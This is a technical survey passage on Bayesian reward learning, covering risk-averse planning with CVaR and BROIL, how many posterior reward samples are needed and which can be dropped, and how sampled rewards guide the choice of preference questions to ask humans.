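The experiment reduced the posterior to 20 samples. With equal weights and α = 0.95, the tail is the single worst sample. The result therefore supports mixing the mean with the worst case, but it doesn't show that averaging over a longer tail is better than taking the minimum.

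Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, learned from five comparisons in which it never entered a certain region, so the sampled weights for that region ranged from −1 to +1. At test time the region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. The mean weight was positive, and an arm trained on the mean often entered the region, while one trained with PG-BROIL at λ = 0.15 avoided it. With no evidence about the region and a symmetric prior, the exact mean would be zero, so the positive value was probably due to chance in a small sample.

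In the Atari game Boxing, the mean reward put most weight on landing punches and little on the risk of being hit. PG-BROIL scored 23.9 ± 13.5 with λ = 0.3, its best setting, and no other method scored above 1.7. The Reacher and Boxing experiments used only three seeds each, and the spreads are wide.

The best λ differed from task to task, and Javed and colleagues could identify it only because they knew what good behaviour was. An agent that is uncertain about the reward can't tune λ this way, so somebody has to choose it in advance, based on how much average return they would give up to avoid a loss of a given size.

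### Planning for the worst case

The older alternative is to maximise the return under the worst sample, as the planner in *Inverse Reward Design* does. CVaR is equivalent to this when 1 − α is no larger than the worst sample's weight. At lower α they differ because CVaR takes the weights into account. CVaR is also the lowest average return that reweighting the samples can produce if no weight grows by more than a factor of 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.9, a sample with a weight of one in a million and a return of −500 can therefore lower CVaR by only about 0.005, whereas a worst-case planner would treat the −500 as certain.

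CVaR also converges as samples accumulate, whereas the minimum keeps falling. If a policy's returns follow a Gaussian across the belief, CVaR at α = 0.9 converges to about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean. The expected minimum is about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean with 100 samples and 3.9 with 10,000.

Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with a worst-case method that uses no belief at all, Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning. In their version, an opponent may choose any θ whose absolute entries sum to at most one. The worst margin over the demonstrator is then

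min over θ of θ · (μ(π) − μ_E) = −max_j |μ_j(π) − μ_E,j|

This is never positive, and it reaches zero only if the policy exactly matches the demonstrator's total for every feature. A policy therefore cannot score higher by improving on the demonstrator. On the red and white grid, the method's policy avoided the red cells but moved so randomly that it did not always reach the exit quickly.

An intermediate approach draws N reward functions from the belief, updates the policy under the k worst of them, and repeats this with fresh draws. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) uses this k-of-N method with an ensemble of neural networks as the belief. At k = N the method optimises the mean, and with k = 1 and a large N it approaches the worst case. If k/N stays fixed while N grows, the objective approaches CVaR. For small N it is less pessimistic than CVaR. With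 the five-valued prior, a step in the grey region is worth −210 on average under 1-of-10, compared with −270 under CVaR at α = 0.9.

In their first test, Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 reward networks on handwritten digits, then showed the agent pictures of clothing. The agent received a reward of 1 for labelling a digit correctly, 0 for a wrong label and 0.25 for asking for help. With a single network, it asked for help on less than 2 per cent of the clothing pictures. With 1-of-20, it asked on 89 per cent if it chose the worst network separately for each picture, but on only 29 per cent if it chose one worst network for all the pictures. This is because a network that predicts low rewards overall can still predict a high reward for a particular picture. The step-by-step and whole-trajectory planners in *Inverse Reward Design* differ in the same way. On ordinary digits, all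 versions remained 96 to 99 per cent accurate.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) extends the k-of-N method to settings where the agent may never accurately estimate some rewards.

Full pessimism can support guarantees that BROIL lacks. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealised agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of models of the world. They prove that, under an assumption about these models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing unprecedented events. Such an agent has little reason to explore, so it sometimes hands control to a mentor. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and it hands over control less and less often.

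Some methods subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean instead. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists this rule beside the mean and the minimum as ways to combine an ensemble of reward models. However, the rule also penalizes a plan for returns above its mean. Suppose a plan is worth 500 under 5 per cent of the belief and 0 under the rest. Its mean is 25, but a penalty of 0.01 times the variance lowers its score to −94, while its CVaR at α = 0.9 is 0.

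### Uncertainty about rarely compared behaviour

Some methods that combine learned rewards with CVaR don't measure uncertainty over reward functions. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that people compare some trajectories much more often than others. A trajectory that won 3 of 4 comparisons has the same success rate as one that won 75 of 100, but its rating is less reliable.

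Uncertainty-Aware Preference-based Reinforcement Learning (UA-PbRL) models each trajectory's chance of beating an average one with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of wins and losses. If the counts start at one each, the standard deviation is 0.18 for the first trajectory and 0.04 for the second. The method uses this distribution as a prior when it estimates the trajectory's reward. It then trains a network to output a Gaussian for the reward at each step, learns the resulting distribution of returns and improves the policy's CVaR over those returns.

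The CVaR in UA-PbRL mixes the spread of the reward model with randomness in the environment. UA-PbRL also draws a separate random reward at each step, whereas PG-BROIL applies each reward sample to a whole trajectory. If the reward at each of 100 steps has a standard deviation of 1, independent errors partly cancel and the total has a standard deviation of 10, but it would be 100 if the error were the same at every step. UA-PbRL can therefore understate the risk of a consistent mistake about what people want.

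It is also unclear how closely the learned spread follows the number of comparisons. The printed training loss is the squared difference between a sampled reward and its updated value, and by itself this loss is smallest when the Gaussian has no spread.

UA-PbRL reduced bad outcomes in the experiments. On a simulated four-legged robot, the average return over the worst 10 of 100 episodes was −2,215, compared with −3,092 for standard preference learning, and the time in a risky region fell from 58 steps to 22. The mean return was slightly lower, at −1,896 compared with −1,815. Replacing the learned Beta distribution with a uniform one lowered the worst-10 average to −2,577, and replacing CVaR with the mean lowered it to −2,635, so both parts seem to help. Each result comes from four seeds.

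Xu and colleagues created the risky regions by adding noise to the robot's movements, which also made the trajectories there more varied and meant that each was compared less often. An agent would therefore have stayed away from these regions whether it was avoiding noisy movement or poorly known rewards. They did not include PG-BROIL as a baseline, so the results don't show which kind of CVaR protects better when the reward function is in doubt.

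## How many samples are enough, and which can be dropped?

The number of reward samples an agent needs depends on what it computes from them. Estimating a mean takes the fewest. In the grey-region test of the previous section, each step in the region adds an unknown bonus b, whose five-valued prior has a mean of +5 and a standard deviation of about 118. The average of N independent draws has a standard error of 118/√N, which is 26 with 20 draws and 5 with about 560. The agent needs more than 2,000 draws before it can be fairly sure that the mean is positive. If the samples have unequal weights, the effective sample size roughly replaces N.

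### Rare bad cases

Most of that spread comes from b = −500, which has a probability of 0.05. A set of 20 independent draws omits this value 36 per cent of the time, and a set of 100 omits it 0.6 per cent of the time. Without it, the mean of the remaining values is about +31.6 instead of +5, and the CVaR at α = 0.9 is −21 instead of −270. An agent using such a set would readily cross the region, and nothing in the set would show that a value is missing.

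To have a 95 per cent chance of including a case with probability p, the agent needs

N = log 0.05 / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

independent draws, which is 59 for p = 0.05 and 299 for p = 0.01. Measuring how probable the case is takes far more. If −500 turns up twice in 20 draws, the agent puts its probability at 0.1, and the mean comes out at about −22. Bringing the standard error down to a tenth of p takes about 1,900 draws for p = 0.05 and 9,900 for p = 0.01.

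### When the samples come from the prior

These numbers assume draws from the posterior itself. An agent that draws from the prior and reweights needs more, and Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, work out how many. Their answer uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the importance weight under the posterior p:

KL = E_p[log(p/q)]

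About exp(KL) samples from q are necessary and sufficient if the logarithm of the importance weight stays close to its average.

If q is the prior, KL measures how much the agent has learned from the feedback, and each bit doubles the number of samples needed. Feedback that narrows a uniform prior on ten features to a tenth of its range in each has a KL of 10 log 10, so exp(KL) is ten billion, the same number as in the earlier count of draws that land in the plausible region. The lawn robot learns much less, with an exp(KL) of 1.09 after one answer and 2.6 after ten.

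With far fewer than exp(KL) samples, the agent can be confident in the wrong reward functions. Nearly all the sampled reward functions then explain the feedback less well than a typical draw from the posterior would. Because the weights are normalised to sum to one, the agent still puts all its belief on them, even though they may hold only a small fraction of the true posterior probability.

The threshold is only a rough guide. Suppose a reward depends on 100 independent yes-or-no facts about a person, each with probability 0.5 before the feedback and 0.7 after it. This is equivalent to an example in Chatterjee and Diaconis. The threshold is about 3,700 samples, but the typical fluctuation in the log weight corresponds to a factor of nearly 50 in either direction. A calculation based on the variance would give 2.8 million samples. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*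 (2026) points out that the theorems are more precise than the threshold alone, since they bound the error at any distance above or below it.

In *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) show that, in certain limits, importance sampling must fail for some bounded function if the sample size grows more slowly than 1 + χ², the measure of mismatch from the second section. Their formula for Gaussian beliefs shows that more precise feedback requires more samples. When the noise is already small, halving it doubles the required number for one feature and multiplies it by about 1,000 for ten. Only directions that the feedback gives information about count, so a robot with a hundred features needs no extra samples for those its owner's answers tell it nothing about.

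Tempering requires far fewer samples. If each stage has a KL divergence of one nat, the sample-size threshold at each stage is e, or about 2.7, provided the MCMC moves spread the samples over the whole intermediate posterior.

For a rare case, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the posterior in the formula with the posterior restricted to that case. Draws from the full posterior then give a threshold of 1/p, or 20 for b = −500. The agent can lower this threshold by oversampling the dangerous value. If it draws −500 half the time and gives those draws an importance weight of 0.1, the threshold falls to 2, and the chance of missing −500 in 20 draws is about one in a million. This only works if someone already knows roughly which reward functions would make a plan disastrous.

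The agent cannot reliably tell from its own samples whether N is large enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a common test, which stops once the estimated variance is small, will probably stop by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is. They suggest instead accepting N when the largest weight's average share of the total falls below, say, 0.01. They also give an example where this test fails. Suppose a million reward functions are equally likely before the feedback, and afterwards one holds half the belief while the rest share the other half equally. With 1,000 draws from the prior, the agent will almost certainly miss that one. Each draw then has a share of 0.001, so the test accepts N.

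### A bound on policy loss

Brown and Niekum turn a finite set of posterior samples into a statement about one particular policy π. For each sample, they compute the policy loss, meaning how far π falls short of the best policy under that reward:

Z_i = V*(θ_i) − V_π(θ_i)

They want an upper bound on the α-quantile of this loss, the level that it stays below with probability α. If the samples are independent, each falls below the true quantile with probability α, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. The agent can therefore sort the losses from smallest to largest and go a little past the place where the quantile should be. For confidence 1 − δ, the place is

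k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉,

where z is the matching normal quantile (1.645 for 95 per cent) and the brackets round up. The k-th smallest loss is the bound.

In their grid experiments, Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 MCMC steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th draw, leaving 495 samples. The bound is the 478th smallest loss at α = 0.95 and the 494th, or second largest, at α = 0.99. With small sets, the formula overstates the confidence. At α = 0.95 it gives the largest loss as the bound with only 28 samples, when the true confidence is 76 per cent. The exact binomial calculation requires 59 samples, because the largest loss exceeds the quantile only if at least one sample comes from the worst 5 per cent.

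The bound was tested on 200 random nine-by-nine grids with eight terrain features and error-free demonstrations. For policies from an earlier learning algorithm, the 0.95 bound held in 98 per cent of cases. On average, it exceeded the true loss by 0.94 after one demonstration and by 0.13 after nine. An older theoretical bound for the same algorithm, calculated without a posterior, exceeded the true loss by 143 and 48 respectively. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the sample-based bound after one.

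A second test used a driving simulator in which a car moves faster than the traffic. From one demonstration of 100 steps, Brown and Niekum ranked three policies by the bound at α = 0.95, and compared it with a worst-case bound that allows any reward function whose absolute weights sum to one:

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from samples | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
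| Ignores cars, changes lanes at random | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last. That policy stays in the right lane, while the demonstrator used all the lanes, so its feature totals differ most from the demonstrator's. The worst-case reward puts all its weight on that difference. The posterior samples exclude most such rewards.

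The confidence level covers only the error from having finitely many samples. When the demonstrator acted randomly 20 per cent of the time, bounds computed with a rationality parameter of 50 often fell below the true loss, because the agent treated the random actions as deliberate. Parameter values above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds.

### Policies fitted to a small set

The bound also assumes that the policy was chosen without using the samples. If the agent chooses a policy because it does well on the samples, they will tend to overestimate its value.

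Suppose there are 100 plans, each worth 0 on average, and the return of each varies across the belief with a standard deviation of 10, independently of the others. With 20 samples, the estimated averages scatter around zero with a standard error of 2.2. The best of the 100 will look as if it is worth about 5.6, but on fresh samples it will average 0 again. In general,

E[max_π (sample average for π)] ≥ max_π (true average for π),

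because the maximum favours plans whose errors happen to be positive. Linear rewards limit the damage when the agent maximises the mean, since the only errors it can exploit are those in the mean parameter vector, which has one entry per feature.

Objectives that depend on bad cases are more vulnerable to small sample sets. Suppose a map contains 50 unfamiliar terrains, and under the belief each is independently dangerous with probability 0.05. In a set of 20 samples, about 18 of the terrains will be safe in every sample, and a planner that minimises estimated risk will run its path through those. If the path crosses five of them, the estimated risk is zero, but under the full belief the probability that at least one is dangerous is 23 per cent. With 100 samples, every terrain would usually be dangerous in at least one sample.

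Held-out samples reveal the problem:

1. Draw two sets of reward samples from the posterior, preferably from separate Markov chains, because splitting one chain at random would put near-copies in both sets.
2. Optimise the policy on the first set only.
3. Compute its return under every sample in the second set.
4. Compare the mean and the tail on the two sets.

The second set was not used to choose the policy, so its average is not biased upward by that choice. In the terrain example, about 68 of 300 held-out samples would have a danger on the path. With linear rewards the check takes only one dot product per sample, so the agent can optimise on a small set and check on a very large one. But if the agent uses the second set to choose among many policies, the chosen policy's average on that set becomes biased upward too, and the agent needs a third set.

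In their last experiment, Brown and Niekum start from a policy learned from one demonstration and repeatedly change its action in the one state where doing so most lowers the estimated 0.99-quantile loss. The resulting policy sensibly avoids a terrain whose reward is uncertain. But they use the same samples to optimise the policy and to estimate its risk, and they report no check on fresh samples. The confidence level no longer applies to the final policy unless one recomputes the bound with new samples.

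Held-out samples cannot reveal errors they share with the samples being tested. If the sampler misses a peak of the posterior, or the model of the human is wrong, the two sets will agree even though both are wrong.

### Choosing which samples to keep

Dropping samples is worthwhile only if each one is expensive to use, for example because the agent must plan separately for it. The main methods differ in what survives:

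| Method | Preserves | Loses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the lowest weights | Averages, if the dropped weight is small | Rare bad cases | Elementary bound |
| Keep every k-th MCMC draw | Averages, without added bias | Precision | Used on reward functions |
| Stein thinning | The shape of each peak | The relative weight of distant peaks | General statistics |
| Kernel thinning | Averages of smooth functions | Cases rarer than one in the subset's size | General statistics |
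| Merge rewards with the same optimal policy | Mean reward, value of full knowledge | Differences within a group | Algebra for linear rewards |
| Keep the most probable up to a set mass | The likeliest candidates | The remaining mass, however bad | Theory about world models |

**Low weights.** If the agent drops samples with total weight ε and rescales the rest, an average of f changes by

ε × (average over the kept samples − average over the dropped ones).

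If f ranges from 0 to 1, dropping 1 per cent of the weight changes the mean by at most 0.01. For b = −500, ε is 0.05, but the difference is 532, so the mean changes by 26.6. A low weight therefore justifies dropping a sample only if its returns are also similar to those of the other samples. Later feedback may also raise the weight of a sample that looks improbable now.

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that a full chain usually gives more precise means than one thinned to every k-th draw, for the same amount of computation, because even correlated draws carry some separate information. But the loss can be small. In the earlier example of a million draws with a correlation of 0.99, keeping every hundredth leaves 10,000 draws, equivalent to about 4,600 independent ones, compared with 5,000 for the full chain. The agent then stores 1 per cent of the samples and retains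 92 per cent of the precision.

*Statistically efficient thinning of a Markov chain sampler* (2015) proves that if correlations are positive and do not grow with distance along the chain, thinning improves efficiency once using a draw takes enough computation compared with generating it. In Bayesian REX, generating a draw takes milliseconds while planning for it may take hours, which strongly favours thinning. PolicyWalk, which learns from demonstrations, already plans for every draw during sampling, so thinning saves less. Brown and Niekum thinned their chains to reduce correlation, but did not compare the results with those from full chains.

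**Stein thinning.** Riabiz, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Thinning of MCMC Output*, choose the subset by how well it matches the posterior. To measure the match without knowing the normalising constant, they use functions whose average under the posterior is known to be zero. If such a function has a nonzero average over the subset, the subset is unbalanced. The kernel Stein discrepancy is the largest imbalance over a whole class of these functions, and computing it requires only the gradient of the log posterior. The algorithm repeatedly adds the draw θ that minimises

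k_P(θ, θ) + 2 Σ_j k_P(θ_j, θ),

where the θ_j are the draws chosen so far. The first term is large where the log posterior is steep, which is typical of improbable regions, and the second discourages draws close to those already chosen. The method thus skips the burn-in automatically and can correct a chain that spent too long in one area. Riabiz and colleagues tested it on parameters of differential equations.

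Bénard, Staber and Da Veiga (2023) show in *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning* that Stein thinning can badly misrepresent how much probability each peak of a distribution holds. They drew 3,000 points from a distribution with 20 per cent of its probability in one peak and 80 per cent in another, and used Stein thinning to select 300. Over 100 repetitions, an average of 53 per cent of the selected points came from the smaller peak. Near a peak with weight w, the log density is log w plus a term for the peak's shape, and log w disappears from the gradient because it is constant. The discrepancy is therefore barely affected by how much probability each distant peak holds, and for two similar peaks it is lowest near an even split. Stein thinning can also select many points on the line midway between two peaks, where the gradient is zero but the probability is low. Bénard and colleagues propose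 a regularised version to reduce both problems.

In the four-state world, such a subset could include all three explanations of the expert's behaviour but give them the wrong probabilities. An agent could correct these by adding each dropped sample's weight to the nearest kept sample. *Optimizing Kernel Discrepancies via Subset Selection* (2025) suggests optimising the discrepancy of the whole subset instead of adding draws one at a time, but a better search would not solve the problem because the discrepancy itself is insensitive to the weights of the peaks. The standard method also assumes a smooth density over all of parameter space, whereas many reward learners fix the length of θ, which confines it to a surface within that space.

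**Kernel thinning.** A coreset is a small subset that gives nearly the same averages as the full set. *Kernel Thinning* (Dwivedi and Mackey, 2021) builds one by dividing the draws into halves with nearly the same averages, dividing those again, and refining the best of the resulting subsets. Reducing a million draws from a fast-mixing chain to 1,000 by regular thinning raises the error from the order of 1/1,000 to the order of 1/32. Kernel thinning keeps it near 1/1,000, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that grow with the number of features. It requires no gradients, but its running time grows as the square of the number of draws. *Distribution Compression in Near-linear Time* (2021) cuts the time for 65,000 points in ten dimensions from 20 minutes to 1.5.

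The guarantee covers smooth functions, so it doesn't apply to the probability of a disaster, which is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1. Equal weights also make the estimate of that probability coarse, since with 20 samples it must be either zero or at least 5 per cent.

*Scalable Learning of Multivariate Distributions via Coresets* (2026) protects extremes by also keeping points on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the set. That method selects data points for fitting a statistical model, but the idea suits linear rewards because the lowest value of θ_i · μ(π) over the samples always occurs at a corner of their hull. Keeping every corner therefore preserves the worst case exactly for every policy. However, if all the θ_i have Euclidean length one, every distinct sample is a corner, so the agent can't drop any of them.

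If several reward samples share an optimal policy, the agent can replace them with their weighted average and give it their combined weight. The overall mean reward stays the same. The shared policy is also optimal for the averaged reward, so the weighted average of the optimal values, Σ w_i V_i, doesn't change either. The agent can therefore still calculate how much full knowledge of the reward would be worth.

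Suppose the robot can take one step in the grey region or avoid it for a return of zero. Merging −500 with −40 gives −270 with weight 0.1, and merging 40 with 50 gives 45.7 with weight 0.7. With b = 0 left unmerged, the mean is still +5. But at α = 0.95 the CVaR of taking the step rises from −500 to −270, because merging averages the worst case with a milder one. The merged set also predicts the person's answers less accurately, since likelihoods are not linear in the reward. And rewards that share an optimal policy in one environment may have different optimal policies after a change, like the new door in the four-state world. The agent should therefore keep the original samples if it will receive more feedback or move to another environment.

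**The most probable models.** Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent ranks its models by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until their total probability exceeds β. A higher β keeps more models, which makes the agent more cautious. As evidence accumulates, the predictions of all the kept models converge to those of the true model, if it was among the initial candidates. This result does not carry over directly to reward learning, because the agent observes the rewards that its models predict, whereas a reward learner does not observe rewards.

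With the five-valued prior, the rule is very sensitive to β. At β = 0.85 the robot keeps 50, 40 and 0, so the worst case is 0. At β = 0.9 it also keeps either −40 or −500. These two values are equally probable and the rule breaks ties arbitrarily, so the worst case may be either. At β = 0.95 it keeps all five values, and the worst case is −500. The rule is even harder to apply to MCMC output, because every stored draw has the same weight. The agent must then rank the samples by posterior density, and this order can change if the same reward functions are described with different parameters.

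## How do the samples help choose what to ask the human?

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to lead to a better plan. The agent doesn't know the answer beforehand, but each reward sample predicts it, so the agent can compute a question's value as an average over the stored set. For a question Q, the predicted probability of answer q is

P(q) = Σ w_i p(q | Q, θ_i)

To calculate how much a question adds to the return, the agent reweights the samples for each possible answer and finds the best average return under each set of new weights. It then averages these returns using P(q) and subtracts the best average return under the current weights.

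This calculation requires a new plan for every possible answer to every candidate question. With 500,000 candidates and two possible answers to each, the robot would have to solve a million planning problems before asking anything. Most methods therefore score each question by how much its answer would reveal about the reward function, which takes less compute.

### Volume removal and information gain

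Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, introduced a score called volume removal. The weights sum to one before the answer. After the agent multiplies them by the likelihood of answer q, but before it normalises them, they sum to P(q). The answer has therefore removed 1 − P(q) of the belief's volume. The agent picks the question with the largest removal in the worse case:

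volume removed = min over q of [1 − P(q)]

With two options, this is at most 0.5, which happens when both answers are equally likely. A later version averages over the answers instead, which gives 1 − Σ P(q)² and is also highest when all answers are equally likely.

The alternative is to maximise the expected drop in the belief's entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a continuous belief is hard to estimate from samples. But the answer reveals exactly as much about the reward, on average, as the reward would reveal about the answer, so the agent can work with the entropy of the answer instead:

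information gain = H(P) − Σ w_i H(p_i), with H(p) = −Σ_q p(q) log₂ p(q)

Here p_i is the distribution of answers under sample i. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the rewards they might have. A question scores well if each sample gives one answer a high probability and that answer differs between samples.

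Take the lawn robot before any feedback, with penalties of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for crossing, equal weights and β = 1. It considers three questions:

- Q1: two lawn crossings, one of which saves 0.01 more time.
- Q2: cross once, which saves 3, or go around.
- Q3: cross on four deliveries, which saves 10 in all, or go around each time.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume removed | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
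| Entropy of the predicted answer | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Average entropy under each sample | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Information gain in bits | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Gain in average return for one delivery | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Volume removal ranks Q1 above Q2, although the answer to Q1 leaves every weight unchanged. Under every sample, the owner is nearly indifferent between the two crossings in Q1, so the answer is nearly random. Volume removal treats this randomness as if it came from the robot's uncertainty about the reward, while information gain subtracts it. Q3 is the best question because its options differ by at least 2 under every sample, and two samples favour each option. It provides most of the 0.25 that full knowledge of the penalty would add.

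*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) proves that a question with K identical options achieves the highest possible volume removal. (The printed proof uses a different score from the paper's algorithm, squaring each sample's probabilities before averaging, but the result holds for both.) The paper also gives a less extreme example, in which a car that is unsure whether to merge at 20 or 30 miles per hour might halve the range by asking whether its passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1. A person couldn't tell those two speeds apart, although another robot could answer the question.

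Volume removal has a guarantee, and information gain has no comparable one. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) restates the result that choosing one question at a time removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy, after ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For ε = 0.05, that is three times as many. But the guarantee concerns the unnormalised volume. Ten questions that each offer two identical options would remove 99.9 per cent of that volume, yet the robot would learn nothing from them, which is why Bıyık and colleagues say the result is not very informative about learning.

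### Finding questions quickly

For linear rewards, scoring a comparison takes one dot product per sample, between θ_i and the difference in the two trajectories' feature totals. Sadigh and colleagues search the continuous space of trajectories for the best pair. Bıyık and Sadigh instead generate 500,000 random pairs once, store their features, and score every pair with 1,000 samples.

They also select ten questions at a time, so that the person doesn't have to wait after each answer. The ten highest-scoring pairs would often be near-copies of each other. One of their remedies is to start with the 200 highest-scoring pairs, find the two most similar, drop the lower-scoring one, and repeat until ten remain. Each question in a batch is chosen without knowing the answers to the others, so in the worst case the guarantee requires ten times as many questions.

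### What the driving and robot experiments found

In a driving simulator, Sadigh and colleagues found that questions chosen by volume removal led to the right reward faster than questions that were not actively chosen. To measure progress they use alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the true parameter vector θ* and the samples:

m = (1/N) Σ (θ* · θ_i) / (|θ*| |θ_i|)

It equals 1 when every sample points in the true direction. Bıyık and Sadigh instead take the cosine for the mean vector. That cosine doesn't measure the samples' spread, so it can equal 1 after a single comparison, as in the earlier ten-feature example.

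Comparisons are slow at the start because one answer between two options carries at most one bit. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, therefore begin with a demonstration, use it to form the belief, and then ask questions. They call the method DemPref. Bıyık and colleagues tested it with simulated people and volume-removal questions. They report how many questions the robot needed without a demonstration to match the alignment it reached with one demonstration and ten questions:

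| Task | Questions needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 20 |

Three demonstrations worked better than one for landing and, early on, for driving, but worse for the robot arm. Bıyık and colleagues attribute the worse result to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations with the arm. Another possible cause is that their likelihood for demonstrations, exp(βθ · μ), omits the normaliser that depends on θ, and the resulting error grows with each added demonstration.

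They also argue that demonstrations should come before questions. A demonstration gives the robot the same information whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. This argument holds for a single question but doesn't prove the claim for a longer series, because the best next question may not be the start of the best series. In simulations with 15 questions, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

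Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations and with one demonstration plus 15 questions. They thought the robot did the task better after the questions and preferred that system, but they did not find it easier to use. Several complained about the roughly 45-second wait for each question.

Information gain did better than volume removal in all four simulated tasks, each repeated 100 times. In a further study, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car and a ball-tossing robot, and 12 answered questions about the real arm. Each person got 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method a question came from. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in every task. For the car and the tossing robot, they could also tell the options apart more often with information gain, and they preferred the behaviour that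 resulted from it.

Letting people answer "about equal" narrowed the gap between the methods. In the model Bıyık and colleagues use, people shown two identical options give this answer 46 per cent of the time and each of the other two answers 27 per cent of the time. Because the three answers are not equally likely, a question with identical options no longer has the highest volume removal.

### When to stop asking

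If each question has a penalty in the same units as information, the robot can subtract it from the information gain and stop when the best remaining score is negative. Bıyık and colleagues present this rule as optimal, but their proof treats later questions as fixed in advance. Suppose the best remaining question is which of two rooms the owner uses, and its penalty is slightly larger than its information gain. The robot would stop, even though the answer may show which follow-up question to ask, and the two questions together may provide enough information to outweigh their combined penalty.

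The rule can also make the agent stop asking too early if the weights have degenerated, because a question's information gain can't exceed the entropy of the weights. After ten identical answers, the lawn robot's four weights have an entropy of about 0.6 bits, so no question can score higher than that, however uncertain the true penalty still is. The agent should rejuvenate its samples before deciding to stop.

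### Asking people to choose between reward functions

The options in a question can also be reward functions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses such questions to learn more than inverse reward design can from a designer's single hand-written reward.

In their example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first penalises only price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she finishes without having thought about overnight flights. Her reward function shows that the $7 flight is best, but not how she would rank the others.

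In Active Inverse Reward Design, the agent asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would select the $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best one available, but her choice of the second shows that she dislikes flying overnight. The likelihood is the same as in inverse reward design, except that its normaliser sums over only the few options in the question, so the agent can compute it exactly.

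The best question of five reward functions from a pool of 100 is one of about 75 million. Mindermann and colleagues search greedily:

1. Draw the pool at random, and plan once in the training environment for each reward function in it.
2. Start the question with one reward function from the pool.
3. Try adding each of the others, compute the information gain of the enlarged question, and keep the best addition.
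4. Repeat step 3 until the question has five options.

The greedy search takes about 400 evaluations and no further planning. A small pool of samples is enough because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The true reward doesn't have to be in the pool, since the agent keeps its belief over a much larger set. In the tests, the greedy search did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random questions.

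In a second type of question, Alice sets the weights of one or a few features while the others stay fixed. The algorithm chooses which features she sets and what weights the others have. These questions need more computation, up to a few seconds each.

Mindermann and colleagues tested both types on a choice among 100 flights and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. The belief covered a million candidate reward functions, and a simulated designer answered 20 questions. The agent then planned with the mean reward in 100 new environments. Actively chosen questions often recovered the true reward and led to much smaller losses than random questions or ordinary inverse reward design, which offers the designer every reward function at once. Ordinary inverse reward design did better on the first question. In a smaller test, even random small questions did better than ordinary inverse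 reward design after about five questions, because by then the agent mostly knew the best behaviour and could learn more from how the designer ranked the other behaviours.

The questions can involve simpler rewards than the one the agent is trying to learn. When the true reward also depended on products of features, questions about linear rewards were enough to learn it, as long as the agent's belief included rewards with such products. If the agent wrongly assumed a linear reward, it became confident but still performed badly.

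The designer was simulated and had exactly the rationality parameter that the agent assumed. Questions also cannot reveal the weight of a feature, such as lava, that is absent from the training environment.

### Several environments at once

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses missing features by collecting environments in batches as the agent encounters them. The agent picks one question per round for the whole batch, and the human answers it separately for each environment. The agent updates its belief after every answer and carries that belief over to the next batch. Until it has learned the reward, it plans cautiously, using either the worst sampled reward in each state or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

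In simulations, an agent that asked about a single environment behaved almost optimally after about 50 answers, but it never fully identified the reward. With batches of five environments, it fully identified the reward after 15 or 30 answers, depending on how often the batch changed. With batches of ten, it needed only ten answers, all to the same question. The baseline used a weaker search than the best one in Mindermann and colleagues' paper, so the improvement over their method may be smaller than these results suggest.

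Another test introduced new features with each of six batches. The agent reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, at the end of the fourth batch, so it apparently already had the correct weights for features it had not yet encountered. This is probably because the belief covers a finite list of candidates. Once answers about the familiar features single out one candidate, they also determine the weights of the new features. With a continuous prior and independent weights, those answers would provide no information about the new features.

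Cautious planning reduced the variance of the return, by almost half in the test with new features, but the agent gave up much of the reward early on. Liampas reports that such a planner may not pursue its goal and may stay in states rated as safe.

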